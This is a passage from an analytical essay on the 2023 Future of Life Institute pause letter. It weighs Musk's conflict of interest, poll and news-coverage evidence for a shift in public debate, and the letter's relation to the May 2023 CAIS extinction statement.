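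A person can sincerely fear a technology and also want to own it. In May 2023, Musk told CNBC he had been "a huge idiot" for leaving OpenAI before it succeeded. Two months later he launched xAI with staff from DeepMind and Microsoft. Its website listed Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, as an adviser, so Hendrycks evidently did not think Musk's involvement made a safety effort worthless.

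The pause would have required no sacrifice from Musk. His company xAI had no model to stop training, and under FLI's terms it could have trained anything up to GPT-4's level while its larger rivals waited. Its first model, Grok, appeared about seven months after the letter. Pixel Envy's *Grok This* concedes, for anyone who wants "to be pedantic", that the release broke neither condition of the pause, because the six months were over and Grok was, by xAI's own account, no more powerful than GPT-4.

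Musk explained his signature at a technology conference in France in June. Mollman quotes him as saying that he had not expected anyone to agree, but "for the record I just want to say, 'I think we should pause'". That is a coherent reason to sign an open letter, but it doesn't explain why he kept quiet about a company that might have benefited if the others had agreed.

### The letter in court

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing it of abandoning its commitments as a non-profit. In its counterclaims of April 2025, OpenAI (2025) alleged that Musk had "noisily supported" a moratorium days after the "clandestine incorporation" of a competitor. Its lawyers wrote that the moratorium would have stalled OpenAI while everyone else caught up, "most notably Musk". They also alleged that a few weeks after the letter, Musk's personal lawyer demanded confidential documents from OpenAI without mentioning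 the new company.

OpenAI's lawyers presented the letter as Musk's, as critics of his signature had feared. In that passage of the counterclaims, they mention neither FLI nor the other signatories, and they attribute to Musk the warning about "profound risks to society and humanity", which FLI wrote. A reader who knew the letter only from the counterclaims would think it was a manoeuvre by one businessman against another.

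Their claim about its effect is doubtful because, by Altman's own account in 2023, a pause would hardly have delayed OpenAI. These allegations also come from a lawsuit over OpenAI's structure and were written two years after the letter, so they can't have affected its reception in 2023, though they may affect how people remember it.

When OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, cross-examined Musk in April 2026, he asked why Musk had not disclosed his plans for xAI when he signed the letter. Adi Robertson reported in The Verge's *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (2026) that Musk replied that it was "just an open, non-binding letter" that hundreds of others had signed. This reply misses the point of the question, since readers of a non-binding letter may also want to know who stands to profit. Robertson summarised the exchange in a few lines, so the full wording may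 have been more favourable to one side than the summary is. *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (Ortutay, 2026), an Associated Press report on the cross-examination, did not mention the letter, which suggests that it played a small part.

A remark by the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, is more telling about Musk as a messenger. When his lawyers wanted to present testimony on the dangers of AI, she called it "ironic" that their client was building a company in the same field "despite these risks", according to Seetharaman, Bensinger and colleagues (2026). She excluded the subject because the trial was not about AI safety, and would presumably have done so for any plaintiff. But she first responded to the warning by commenting on Musk himself. By then he had run an AI company for three years, so her reaction is a poor guide to how people saw him in March 2023.

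In May 2026 the jury found unanimously that Musk had sued OpenAI too late (Ostrovsky, 2026, *Musk's Failed OpenAI Lawsuit Underscores xAI's Struggles*). The verdict therefore did not settle why he signed the letter.

### Did his name change anyone's mind?

The letter's best-known opponents mostly objected to the pause itself, for reasons that would have applied without Musk's involvement. If his signature had discredited the request, they should have talked about him. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had left Google to warn about AI, is among the critics Mollman lists. He thought that if the research did not happen in America it would happen in China. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the pause a collective action problem and guessed that the organisers had meant it as "a conversation starter". Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, said it was "not plausibly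 implementable". Altman, Ng and LeCun also objected to the proposal.

There were exceptions. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, one of the researchers who objected to FLI's citations, told Reuters it was "pretty rich" for Musk to sign a letter that warned of propaganda and untruth, since misinformation on Twitter had reportedly risen after he bought it. She also said Twitter's plan to charge researchers for its data had already hampered her laboratory's work on misinformation. Her complaint had nothing to do with xAI. Experts on misinformation regarded Musk as part of a problem that FLI's letter warned about.

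Musk's name may have done more damage among people who never gave their reasons, such as readers who saw it in a headline and read no further. To measure this, researchers would need to show some people the letter with Musk's name and others the same letter with only Bengio's and Russell's, then compare the answers of Democrats and Republicans. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment for this letter. The behaviour of politicians is weaker evidence. In the Senate in May, a Republican raised the moratorium and two Democrats rejected it, which would be consistent with Musk repelling Democrats. But the two senators gave other reasons, and Karine Jean-Pierre, speaking for a Democratic president, had treated the letter with respect in March.

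Musk's signature may have done more harm with OpenAI. FLI could not get a joint pause without the company, and Musk was openly hostile to it. Altman had little reason to agree to a pause under headlines about Musk, because it would have looked like giving in to him. Altman would very probably have refused anyway, but Musk was close to the worst public face FLI could have chosen if it seriously wanted Altman's agreement.

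### What his name brought

The headlines also support the defence. Editors put Musk first because they expected his name to interest readers, and it probably brought the letter to many people who had never heard of Bengio. If FLI mainly wanted to make the subject respectable, wide attention was arguably worth some suspicion.

Those who defend Musk's signature can't credit it with all the attention the letter received. OpenAI had released GPT-4 two weeks earlier, and a letter from Bengio, Russell, Wozniak, Harari and a thousand others would have been news without him. It would likely have been a smaller story, with more reputable names in the headlines. Whether that would have helped or hurt FLI depends on how much suspicion his name caused, and there is no good measure of that.

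Defenders also point out that Bengio and Russell signed. This is a good answer to the claim that the letter was Musk's scheme, because neither scientist had any evident reason to help him catch up with OpenAI. But it could not persuade readers who saw only the headlines, because they did not know the two had signed.

Turning Musk away would also have caused problems. FLI would have refused its most important early donor even though he agreed with the letter, and he could still have endorsed it to his enormous Twitter following. Reporters might then have written about the refusal. FLI would also have needed a rule it could apply to others. Excluding everyone with a commercial interest in AI would have meant losing Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture, and shutting out the heads of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, whose agreement FLI was seeking.

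### What FLI could have known in March

FLI could have foreseen that Musk would dominate the coverage, since he was among the most famous people in the world. His quarrel with OpenAI was public, and so was his foundation's $4 million gift, which Fortune had reported three months earlier. From those facts, FLI could also have predicted the accusation about slowing down the competition.

Musk had not announced X.AI when Tegmark laughed off the accusation, and there is no sign that anyone at FLI knew of the company. The revelation on 14 April was therefore partly bad luck. But Musk had co-founded OpenAI and fallen out with it, so FLI already had reason to wonder about his interests and could have asked him about them.

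Accepting Musk's signature was a defensible gamble on publicity, but FLI was careless to accept it without any disclosure of his financial interests. Scientific journals routinely ask authors for such disclosures, and FLI could have asked its most prominent signatories for them and printed the answers beside their names. If Musk had declared X.AI, readers would have learned of it from FLI two weeks before the press found the Nevada filing. If he had concealed it, FLI could have shown in April that he had misled FLI too.

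## The claim that the letter widened the public debate

Musk's name helped the letter reach a large audience, and defenders say this attention did lasting good by making it possible for politicians to talk openly about the dangers of advanced AI. They often say that FLI shifted the Overton window, the range of ideas considered acceptable in public debate.

Joe Overton, a vice president of the Mackinac Center, developed the idea to explain what think tanks do. According to the center, the range of acceptable policies depends less on what politicians personally want than on what they can support "without jeopardizing re-election". Think tanks argue for policies that politicians are afraid to mention, and over time some of those policies become safe. The center's example is charter schools in Michigan, where legislators voted in 2011 to phase out a cap on the schools and the governor signed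 the bill. Passing a law is much better evidence of a shift in what is politically acceptable than many newspaper articles would be.

By this definition, the letter could have become famous without moving the window. Defenders tend to treat three claims as one: that people paid more attention to AI risk, that they changed their minds about it, and that politicians could now support policies they had avoided. To test the first, researchers need daily or weekly counts of news stories, searches or mentions in parliament, to tell a jump after 29 March from a rise that had already started. To test the second, they need to ask similar people the same question before and after the letter. To test the third, they need to show that politicians said or did something new, and find some sign that the letter prompted them.

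### What defenders claimed in 2023

Tegmark told Albergotti that the conversation he had hoped to start had "exploded into the public sphere". He also thought opinion polls had changed since the letter and mentioned a recent one in which two-thirds of Americans wanted some kind of pause.

Axios made a similar case six months after the letter, crediting it with having "helped normalize expressing deep AI fears". As evidence, it cited repeated polls in which voters said they were worried about AI, a White House effort to get safety commitments from technology companies, and a rush by regulators from Europe to China to finish their rules.

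Two signatories defended the letter in Analytics India Magazine's *No, the Infamous 6-Month AI Pause Letter Wasn't a Failure*. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who had been talking about AI risk for more than a decade, said they had put safety "on the public agenda". He said they had proposed six months "for concreteness, to get the discussion going". Michael Osborne, a professor of machine learning at Oxford, said the Overton window did "seem to have shifted" to allow political discussion of AI's possible harms.

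Osborne did not say that the letter had shifted the public debate. The magazine dated the start of the steady stream of warnings from AI insiders to late 2022, around the release of ChatGPT and months before FLI published anything about a pause.

### News coverage

News coverage of AI was already growing before the letter. Columbia Journalism Review published counts from Media Cloud, a database of online news, in which coverage of ChatGPT rose sharply in January and February 2023. The number of Swedish press articles on AI also began to rise in January, according to *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024). Most of those articles made no central argument about risk. Among those that did, articles about short-term risks increased faster than those about long-term risks.

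The largest of these counts comes from Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*. They collected 5,846 articles that mentioned AI from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites, covering the six months before and after ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842. In their abstract, they call this a tenfold rise, but the averages show a little over a sixfold rise. They also found that Google searches for AI surged immediately after the launch.

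The coverage also became more worried. Ryazanov and colleagues used software that labels the kind of situation a sentence describes, and the share of labels that were warnings roughly tripled after the launch. Two researchers then read 400 sentences about danger and judged AI to be the source of the danger in about a third of the earlier sentences and about two-thirds of the later ones. Much of the increase came from sentences about particular abuses such as fraud, but the share about vague or very broad threats from AI also roughly doubled, from 13% to 28% by one reader's count and from 16% to 30.5% by the other's.

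Defenders of the letter describe this kind of change, but we can't tell from these figures how much of it FLI caused. The researchers split their year of data at the launch of ChatGPT, and the letter made headlines four months into the second half. They also left out paywalled newspapers such as the New York Times, which politicians may be more likely to read.

*Artificial intelligence and existential risk* (Nerlich, 2023) reports a narrower search. On 8 June 2023, Nerlich searched the newspaper database Nexis for articles that mentioned both AI and "existential risk". She found more than 2,000 in English since 2005, with interest growing from about 2017. She mentions the letter in one sentence of her account of 2023. She writes more about Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google at the start of May, and about the extinction statement, which she thought "really sat the cat amongst the pigeons". She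 gives no monthly figures, and her search would miss any report on the letter that didn't use the phrase "existential risk".

So the surge in AI news began without FLI, but the letter still got plenty of attention. Within a day of the main press coverage, a reporter asked the White House about it, and within a week a polling company was asking Americans whether they supported a pause. FLI had brought one new proposal to a great many people.

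### Polls on a pause

YouGov (2023) polled 20,810 American adults on 3 April. It told them that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter calling for a pause on certain large AI systems, citing "profound risks to society and humanity". It then asked whether they would support or oppose "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". Of the respondents, 41% strongly supported a pause, 28% somewhat supported one, 13% opposed it and 18% were unsure.

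The question gave only one side of the argument, so YouGov ran a second poll from 7 to 11 April, randomly giving 1,000 adult citizens one of three wordings. Later that month, Elsey and Moss (2023) of the research organisation Rethink Priorities tried a more neutral version. They wrote that "some" technology leaders had signed, included the opposing view of other technology leaders, and offered a neutral answer, which 20% chose.

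| Poll, April 2023 | People asked | Introduction to the question | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, first poll | 20,810 | The letter and its signatories' fears | 69% | 13% |
| YouGov, second poll | about 330 | None | 57% | 22% |
| YouGov, second poll | about 330 | The letter and its signatories' fears | 61% | 19% |
| YouGov, second poll | about 330 | The letter, the fears and a reply from critics | 60% | 20% |
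| Elsey and Moss | 2,444 | Technology leaders on both sides | 51% | 25% |

A majority supported a pause under every wording. Mentioning the letter raised support by only four points in YouGov's second poll, which could easily be chance because so few people answered each question. Respondents were evidently not just deferring to a thousand technology leaders, though many would have heard of the letter already. The ridicule of late March had not turned the public against a pause.

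But people can approve of a pause without caring much about it. In the same survey, Elsey and Moss found that 72% worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives. When asked for the most likely cause of human extinction, 4% chose AI and 42% chose nuclear war. More people expected AI to do good than harm. Elsey and Moss wondered whether questions on such an unfamiliar subject produced "pseudo-opinions".

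These polls also can't support Tegmark's claim that opinion changed after the letter. No pollster seems to have asked Americans about a six-month pause before FLI proposed one. Support might already have been 57% in February, in which case the letter didn't change it. A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,415 adults, reported by The Hill (2023), can't support the claim either. About six in ten saw AI as a threat to humanity's future, but Ipsos ran the poll from 9 to 15 May, so even if opinion had changed by then, Hinton's warnings might have been responsible.

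Later polls at least show that support for a pause did not collapse when the labs ignored the letter. YouGov asked about a six-month pause again in late August, and 58% were in favour. AI Impacts lists another 2023 poll in which 49% supported and 25% opposed "a legally enforced pause on advanced artificial intelligence research", although the AI Policy Institute, which commissioned it, campaigns for caution.

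### Questions asked before and after

A few pollsters did ask the same question, or nearly the same one, on both sides of the letter.

| What people answered | Before the letter | After the letter | Other events in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is among three events that could cause extinction | 6.9%, December 2022 | 12.3%, April 2023 | GPT-4 |
| A federal agency should regulate AI as the FDA regulates drugs | 55%, January 2023 | 70%, April 2023 | GPT-4 |
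| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 38%, December 2022 | 52%, July–August 2023 | GPT-4, Hinton's departure, extinction statement |

The last row has the best data. Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* draws on a survey of 11,201 adults from a panel recruited by random sampling of home addresses. Concern hardly moved from 37% in 2021 to December 2022, then rose 14 points to 52% in eight months. It was at 52% again in 2026, according to TechSpot. Something in those eight months seems to have changed public opinion for years.

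More people had also heard a lot about AI by August 2023, but that can't fully explain the rise in concern, which was 16 points among people who had heard a lot and 19 among those who had heard a little. The survey is still limited evidence for FLI's defenders because Pew Research Center asked about AI in daily life. Many respondents may have been thinking of privacy, where 53% said AI did more harm than good, rather than of machines that escape human control.

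The first row is closer to FLI's main worry. The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that tries to raise public awareness of such risks, asked Americans to name three events that might cause human extinction in the next century. The share who named AI nearly doubled between December and April. Hinton's departure from Google and the CAIS statement both came after the April survey, so neither can explain the rise. But the April figure was about 43 of 350 people, all recruited online. The Observatory suggested that news about ChatGPT caused the rise, since at least 80% of the participants in every group had heard of the chatbot.

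The middle row compares results from two pollsters. Monmouth University asked its question in January and described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", while Elsey and Moss used a different kind of sample in April. The 15-point difference may come partly from method. Support for regulation also predated the letter. In November 2022, before most people had heard of ChatGPT, a Harris poll for the research organisation MITRE found 82% in favour of government regulation of AI. By 17 April 2023, *Preliminary survey results* (Dreksler, McCaffary et al., 2023) was already reporting that Americans and Europeans "increasingly" agreed AI needed careful management. Large surveys take time to prepare, so this trend had probably started before the letter.

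### Officials who mentioned the letter

The best evidence for the claim that the letter widened the public debate comes from the European Parliament. *EU lawmakers call for summit to control 'very powerful' AI* (Inquirer, 2023) reports that twelve members working on the EU's AI law published their own open letter on 17 April. They asked President Biden and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, to convene a global summit to agree on initial principles for governing very powerful AI. They also promised that the EU law would include rules specifically for foundation models, the large general-purpose models that companies adapt to many uses.

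The MEPs responded directly to the pause letter and asked for a summit within three weeks of the headlines. They disagreed with the letter's more alarmist statements, but they too saw a need for "significant political attention". Fox News reported that they also urged countries, democratic or not, to show restraint in pursuing very powerful AI. That is closer to FLI's main request than anything the American senators said in May.

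Even so, the MEPs gave reasons other than the letter for their rethink. The Next Web quotes them as saying that "widespread public access to powerful AI", along with its rapid improvement over the past year, had prompted them to "pause and reflect on our work". A committee had been due to vote on the law soon afterwards, but postponed the vote after a meeting about the disruption ChatGPT had caused. The MEPs would have had to deal with ChatGPT whatever FLI did. FLI may have given them an occasion to appeal publicly, and perhaps the idea of using an open letter.

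The link to the White House is weaker. When asked in March, the press secretary had pointed only to work already under way. The White House met the heads of AI companies in May and obtained voluntary safety commitments in July. Axios presents this as part of what followed from the letter. The letter may have contributed to the commitments, but Axios cites no official who said so, and its only evidence is the order of events. The commitments were also not much of a victory for FLI, since Aguirre dismissed them as "not nearly up to the task".

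The UK held its AI Safety Summit later still, in November 2023. British newspapers were reporting on the plan by 8 June, ten weeks after the letter made the news and nine days after the extinction statement. Nerlich notes that The Times ran the headline "US will join Sunak summit to rein in 'existential' AI risk" that day. In April the MEPs had asked Biden and von der Leyen to convene a summit, but Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, convened this one.

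In September, Oliver Dowden, his deputy, said the summit was "aimed specifically at frontier AI", which is roughly what FLI had wanted to pause. But Axios pointed out that OpenAI, Meta and regulators already used that term, so Dowden did not necessarily take his subject from FLI. Aguirre had high hopes for the summit but did not claim credit for it.

No official who discussed the letter in Washington or Brussels adopted its request for a pause. By the Mackinac Center's test, the pause therefore did not enter the Overton window in 2023, even though most Americans supported it in polls. A summit on powerful AI and talk of existential risk by government ministers did become acceptable. The letter may have helped with both, but the MEPs' reply is the only strong documentary evidence of a link.

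### What the dates can separate

ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out before the letter, so FLI can't take credit for the interest they aroused. Hinton's warnings and the extinction statement came after it, so the letter could have contributed to them. But there is little reason to think it influenced Hinton, since he opposed the pause.

The labs issued warnings both before and after the letter. FLI's letter quoted an earlier one from OpenAI. On 30 May, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the extinction statement along with Hinton and more than 350 others, as reported by Goudarzi (2023), who called it "yet another warning" from the industry.

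April is therefore the most useful month, because it came after the letter but before Hinton's departure and the extinction statement. A change in April could still be due to GPT-4, which OpenAI released 15 days before the letter made headlines. A weekly count of articles about losing control of AI, from February to May, might distinguish the letter's effect from GPT-4's, but it could not distinguish it from the effect of Yudkowsky's article, which came out the day the letter made headlines. From May onwards, there are too many causes to separate by date.

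The letter very likely made some difference, given how quickly reporters, pollsters and the MEPs responded to it. But the debate would very likely have happened anyway, because ChatGPT had already made AI a political subject and Hinton was about to make fear of it front-page news. A reasonable guess is that FLI brought the argument about losing control of AI forward by a month or so and made a slowdown part of that argument from the start. That would be valuable to people who thought time was short, though it is much less than the letter's defenders usually claim.

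### Could a radical demand have helped the moderates?

Some supporters of a pause also argue that the letter could have helped even if every politician rejected the idea. By asking companies to stop, FLI may have made audits, licences and safety tests look mild. Sociologists call this a positive *radical flank effect*, in which the more extreme members of a movement increase support for its moderates. The effect is negative if they make the whole movement look unreasonable.

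Studies of real movements have trouble telling these apart, because a group may turn radical when the moderates are already winning. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) therefore used two online experiments, with 2,772 participants in total. Each person read about two groups in the same movement. The first group had either a moderate or a radical agenda and, independently, either moderate or radical tactics. The second group was moderate and was described the same way to everyone.

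The first experiment was about an animal rights group. The group had either a moderate agenda of better conditions on factory farms and less meat-eating, or a radical agenda of ending all use of animal products. It used either moderate tactics, which were marches and teach-ins, or radical ones, which included blocking the offices of meat producers, dousing delivery trucks with blood and entrails, and in some cases advocating violence against farmers. The second experiment was about a climate group that wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and heating over 15 years or to end all use of fossil fuels within one year. This group either marched peacefully or damaged company property and threw stones at employees' cars.

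| Average support for the moderate group | First group used moderate tactics | First group used radical tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Animal rights experiment | 5.01 | 5.25 |
| Climate experiment | 69.3 | 73.2 |

The two experiments used different scales, but both increases are about 0.14 of a standard deviation, which is small. Next to people who threw stones, the moderate group looked less radical, so participants identified with it more and supported it more. The radical group itself lost support. Its agenda, unlike its tactics, made no detectable difference to support for the moderates in either experiment. Simpson and colleagues suspect that the public treats actions as better evidence than stated aims.

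They also explain when the benefit might shrink or disappear. Participants read about the two groups in quick succession, which makes them more likely to contrast the two. With more time in between, people's dislike of the radicals might make them view the moderates less favourably. Opponents can encourage this by insisting that the two groups are the same, and moderates can resist it by publicly distancing themselves from the radicals.

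Other experiments had mixed results. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues tested reactions to a British campaign for sustainable university catering (485 participants) and an American campaign against fracking (455). Radicals increased support for the moderates in the British study, but only lost support for themselves in the American one. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements* reports three experiments in which extreme tactics, a category that includes inflammatory rhetoric, made people less willing to support the cause. Earlier research had found that such tactics win publicity.

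The letter doesn't fit the conditions for a positive effect very well. If FLI was the radical flank, its demand was radical but its tactic was not, since an open letter is a very moderate tactic. In Simpson's experiments, radical demands made no difference to support for the moderates. The experiments therefore give little reason to think that asking for a pause made licences more or less popular. They also measured public opinion of campaign groups, and senators choosing between bills may think differently.

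FLI could instead have been the moderate group, with Yudkowsky as its radical flank. This fits a little better, because he wrote about airstrikes, and the radical tactics in the animal rights experiment included advocating violence. But the activists in that experiment also took disruptive action, whereas Yudkowsky had only written an article about what governments should be willing to do. The White House press secretary answered a question about him as if he had signed the letter, and Simpson and his colleagues expect that kind of confusion to weaken the benefit. FLI could have reduced the confusion by stating plainly that it was not asking for what he wanted.

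Yudkowsky's article may have won over more of its readers than it repelled. The Existential Risk Observatory showed each of seven news items about AI risk to a separate group of 50 people, and asked them to estimate the probability of extinction before and after. Readers of his article raised their average estimate by 11 percentage points, more than any other group. Another TIME article on AI risk raised it by about 4. Yudkowsky's readers had seen his whole argument, while the reporters who laughed in the White House briefing room had heard only a sentence of it. But the groups were small, and because people answered right after reading, the effect may not have lasted.

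## The claim that the letter led to the May 2023 extinction statement

Nine weeks after the letter made headlines, the heads of three leading AI labs, none of whom had signed it, signed a public warning about human extinction. The letter's defenders say that FLI helped bring about this warning. If they are right, the letter achieved something important even though no lab paused.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published the extinction statement on 30 May 2023. Its signatories declare in one 22-word sentence that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The CAIS *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists signatories including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. It also notes that no Meta leader had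 signed. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories on the day of publication.

The letter might have led to the statement by giving CAIS the idea, by making such a warning easier to sign, or by showing CAIS what to avoid. The organisers' accounts fit the last explanation best.

### Where the sentence came from

David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher then at the University of Cambridge, proposed the extinction statement's one-sentence format. He later told a Canadian parliamentary committee that he had "initiated" the statement in 2023. He said that extinction had been a taboo subject for most of his time in the field and that researchers feared for their careers if they raised it, but that he had raised it at every opportunity for over a decade. He did not mention the pause letter.

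He did not name a month either, and the press release doesn't include the date CAIS began collecting signatures. The best clue is Roose's report that CAIS first showed the sentence to a few prominent experts, including Hinton, and that some lab employees signed after that. Hinton left Google at the start of May. If CAIS waited until then, it gathered the names in less than a month. But it could have approached him earlier, and Krueger could have had the idea before FLI published the letter. The letter may have come first, but these accounts don't show that it gave Krueger or CAIS the idea.

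On 20 April, between the letter and the statement, Krueger (2023) asked in *Facing AI extinction* why more experts weren't speaking up while AI was improving so fast. FLI has a weak claim to some credit for this. Yudkowsky began his TIME article by responding to the pause letter, a reporter quoted him to press secretary Karine Jean-Pierre at a White House briefing, she laughed, and Krueger opened his piece by objecting to her laughter. But FLI could hardly have planned that, and Krueger had been troubled by experts' silence for years. He and CAIS would probably have produced something like the statement anyway, though perhaps not that May.

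### Whether the letter made it easier to sign

Tegmark had hoped the letter would make it easier for worried people to speak up. If it did, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) should have found them less reluctant two months later. In its introduction to the *Statement on AI Risk*, CAIS wrote that experts, journalists, policymakers and the public were "increasingly discussing" many risks from AI, but that people could still find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe ones. It wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took those risks seriously, so that each worried expert would know about the others and know that they knew too.

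Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, described the same reluctance, telling Roose that the statement was a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had admitted their concerns only in private. He said that even people in AI wrongly believed there were only "a handful of doomers". In an Associated Press story, Cheddar's *Artificial intelligence raises risk of extinction experts warn*, he similarly said that many experts had been "silently speaking among each other".

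Hendrycks had a reason to stress experts' silence, because it made his own statement more newsworthy. Still, he thought in late May that experts were hiding their fears, even though more than a thousand people had signed the March letter about losing control of civilisation. That is hard to reconcile with Tegmark's view that the letter had been extremely successful at legitimising the worry.

The letter may have helped in ways CAIS would not have noticed. A chief executive who had rejected the pause in April could sign the statement to show he took the danger seriously. But none of the lab heads seems to have given this reason in public. Hassabis later said he "thought long and hard" before signing, and would have liked an extra sentence about AI's benefits. He signed because people such as Yann LeCun were dismissing the danger, and he wanted credible people to contradict them. LeCun had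 publicly attacked the pause letter that April, so the letter may have contributed to Hassabis's decision, but Hassabis didn't mention it.

### What CAIS left out

Hendrycks was much clearer about why the statement was so short. He told Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, that readers can lose the main message of a longer text and that "people might object to small details". He told Roose that CAIS had not wanted to dilute the message by pushing "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions". Because the statement was only one sentence, experts could sign it even if they disagreed about how AI might go wrong or what to do about it.

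Hendrycks had seen firsthand how the pause letter was received, though he did not blame it in these remarks. FLI had cited his work in the letter's first footnote, and within days four other researchers cited there had objected. Altman had dismissed the whole request by correcting a detail about GPT-5. The CAIS statement gave critics far fewer details to attack.

| | Pause letter | Extinction statement |
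|---|---|---|
| Length | Several paragraphs, with footnotes | One sentence of 22 words |
| Demand | A halt of at least six months, and a list of governance measures | None |
| Dangers named | Propaganda, lost jobs, nonhuman minds that replace us, loss of control of civilisation | Extinction |
| Checks on names | Incomplete when the letter came out | Email or personal contact |
| Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | None signed | All three signed |
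| Elon Musk | Signed | Absent at publication |

Some of these differences were easier for CAIS to achieve because it had a few hundred names to check, rather than tens of thousands, and was not inviting the whole public to sign. But it also chose a different kind of text. Years later, its *AI Safety Newsletter #65* explained that CAIS had meant to establish a consensus, whereas FLI had called for a specific policy on a clear timetable.

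CAIS was less cautious than FLI in at least one respect, because its statement warned only of extinction, while FLI's letter also raised more familiar worries about propaganda and jobs. Krueger told the Associated Press that extinction caused by systems that get out of control had historically been the most controversial of the ways AI could go badly. The lab heads who had not signed FLI's letter still signed the CAIS statement. This suggests that they had objected more to the demand for a pause than to the warnings about AI. If so, FLI would not have won them over by toning down its language while still calling for a pause.

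Hendrycks also kept the warning separate from any product, telling the Associated Press that nobody was saying GPT-4 or ChatGPT already posed such a danger. He compared CAIS to nuclear scientists in the 1930s who urged caution before anyone had built a bomb. FLI had worried about future systems too, but it called for a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4, so critics could reply that GPT-4 wasn't dangerous.

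### Who signed which text

Many people signed both texts. The table gives some of the best known, so the numbers are minimums.

| Signed | Number | Names |
|---|---|---|
| Both texts | 7 | Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre, Jaan Tallinn, Emad Mostaque, Michael Osborne |
| Only the pause letter | 2 | Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak |
| Only the extinction statement | 6 | Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis, Dario Amodei, Geoffrey Hinton, Bill Gates, Kevin Scott |

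Three of the seven people who signed both the letter and the statement helped to found FLI, so FLI's leaders evidently did not see the statement as a rebuke. Meyer noticed that Musk and Wozniak were missing but gave no reason, and CAIS may not have asked them. The signatories do include Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu, two co-founders of Musk's company xAI, so CAIS did not avoid everyone around him. Hendrycks also advised xAI for an annual salary of $1 and no equity, according to TIME's *Dan Hendrycks*.

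Most of the people who signed only the statement had explained in the spring what they disliked about the letter. Altman, for instance, had wanted more technical nuance. Meyer joked that a 22-word sentence hardly has more nuance, but noted that it avoids the "contentious pause business altogether". Hinton and Hassabis had argued that a pause would fail unless China joined it. They could still believe that and sign the statement, since it contains no plan that depends on China's cooperation.

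Shiri Dori-Hacohen is a more surprising signatory, since she had publicly objected in March to FLI's use of her paper. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson also signed, though he had questioned FLI's choice of six months. Other signatories had taken no part in the dispute over the pause. One of them, the environmentalist Bill McKibben, told Meyer that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier and hoped it might deal with one of these dangers in time.

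The contrast is sharpest at Google DeepMind. Three of its researchers are on FLI's list of prominent signatories of the pause letter, while more than twenty of its staff are on CAIS's list for the extinction statement. Some of them may have signed after the first day, but their chief executive was on the list from the start. Employees who signed the statement were agreeing with him, not asking their own company to stop work as the pause letter's signatories had.

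### How the press and officials responded

In March, Musk dominated the headlines. In May, Roose's headline referred to "industry leaders", Meyer's to Altman, and DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) to executives. Because Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had signed the May statement, readers could no longer dismiss the warning as a rival's attempt to slow OpenAI down.

The CAIS statement left out the letter's call for a pause, Musk's signature and the footnotes, but critics still accused it of hype and distraction. Meyer thought its lack of detail had helped to attract the lab leaders, because it made their technology sound powerful without limiting what they could do next. He also feared a "moral panic". The Associated Press reported a similar complaint, that such warnings from AI's makers advertised their products and distracted people from regulating them. Emily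 Bender, whose paper FLI had cited, wrote that we should worry about what corporations were doing in the name of AI, "not abt Skynet".

Officials seem to have found the statement easier to endorse than the pause letter. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, shared it and wrote that "the government is looking very carefully at this", according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9*. The signatories include US congressman Ted Lieu, Taiwan's digital minister Audrey Tang and two members of the House of Lords. The MEPs who answered the pause letter in April had committed themselves to new rules but distanced themselves from the letter's more alarmist claims. Sunak did not distance himself from the statement's claims, but he also made no commitments.

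In the same newsletter, CAIS presented the White House as having changed its mind, writing that only months after Jean-Pierre's laughter, the Biden administration had published a research plan that called for work on existential risk. But the White House released that plan on 23 May, a week before the statement, so the statement can't have caused it. The letter came early enough that it could have had some influence, though government research plans usually take many months to write. When reporters asked Jean-Pierre about the extinction statement, she said that the country had to mitigate AI's risks in order to seize its opportunities. Her answer was polite, and about as general as the one she gave about the pause letter in March.

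Nobody seems to have counted how often officials cited each text, so the comparison rests on a few examples and some testimony from people who use the statement. One signatory, commenting on *Statement on AI Extinction*, CAIS's announcement on an online forum, writes that they show the sentence and selected names in almost every talk they give to officials, business leaders and charities. They think ChatGPT made it acceptable to say that AI could be very capable, and that the statement made it acceptable to talk about existential risk. They do not mention the pause letter. Hassabis values the statement for a similar reason, because people can now answer anyone who cites LeCun's doubts by pointing out that Hinton, Bengio and the heads of the labs disagree.

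### Did the bolder text help the milder one?

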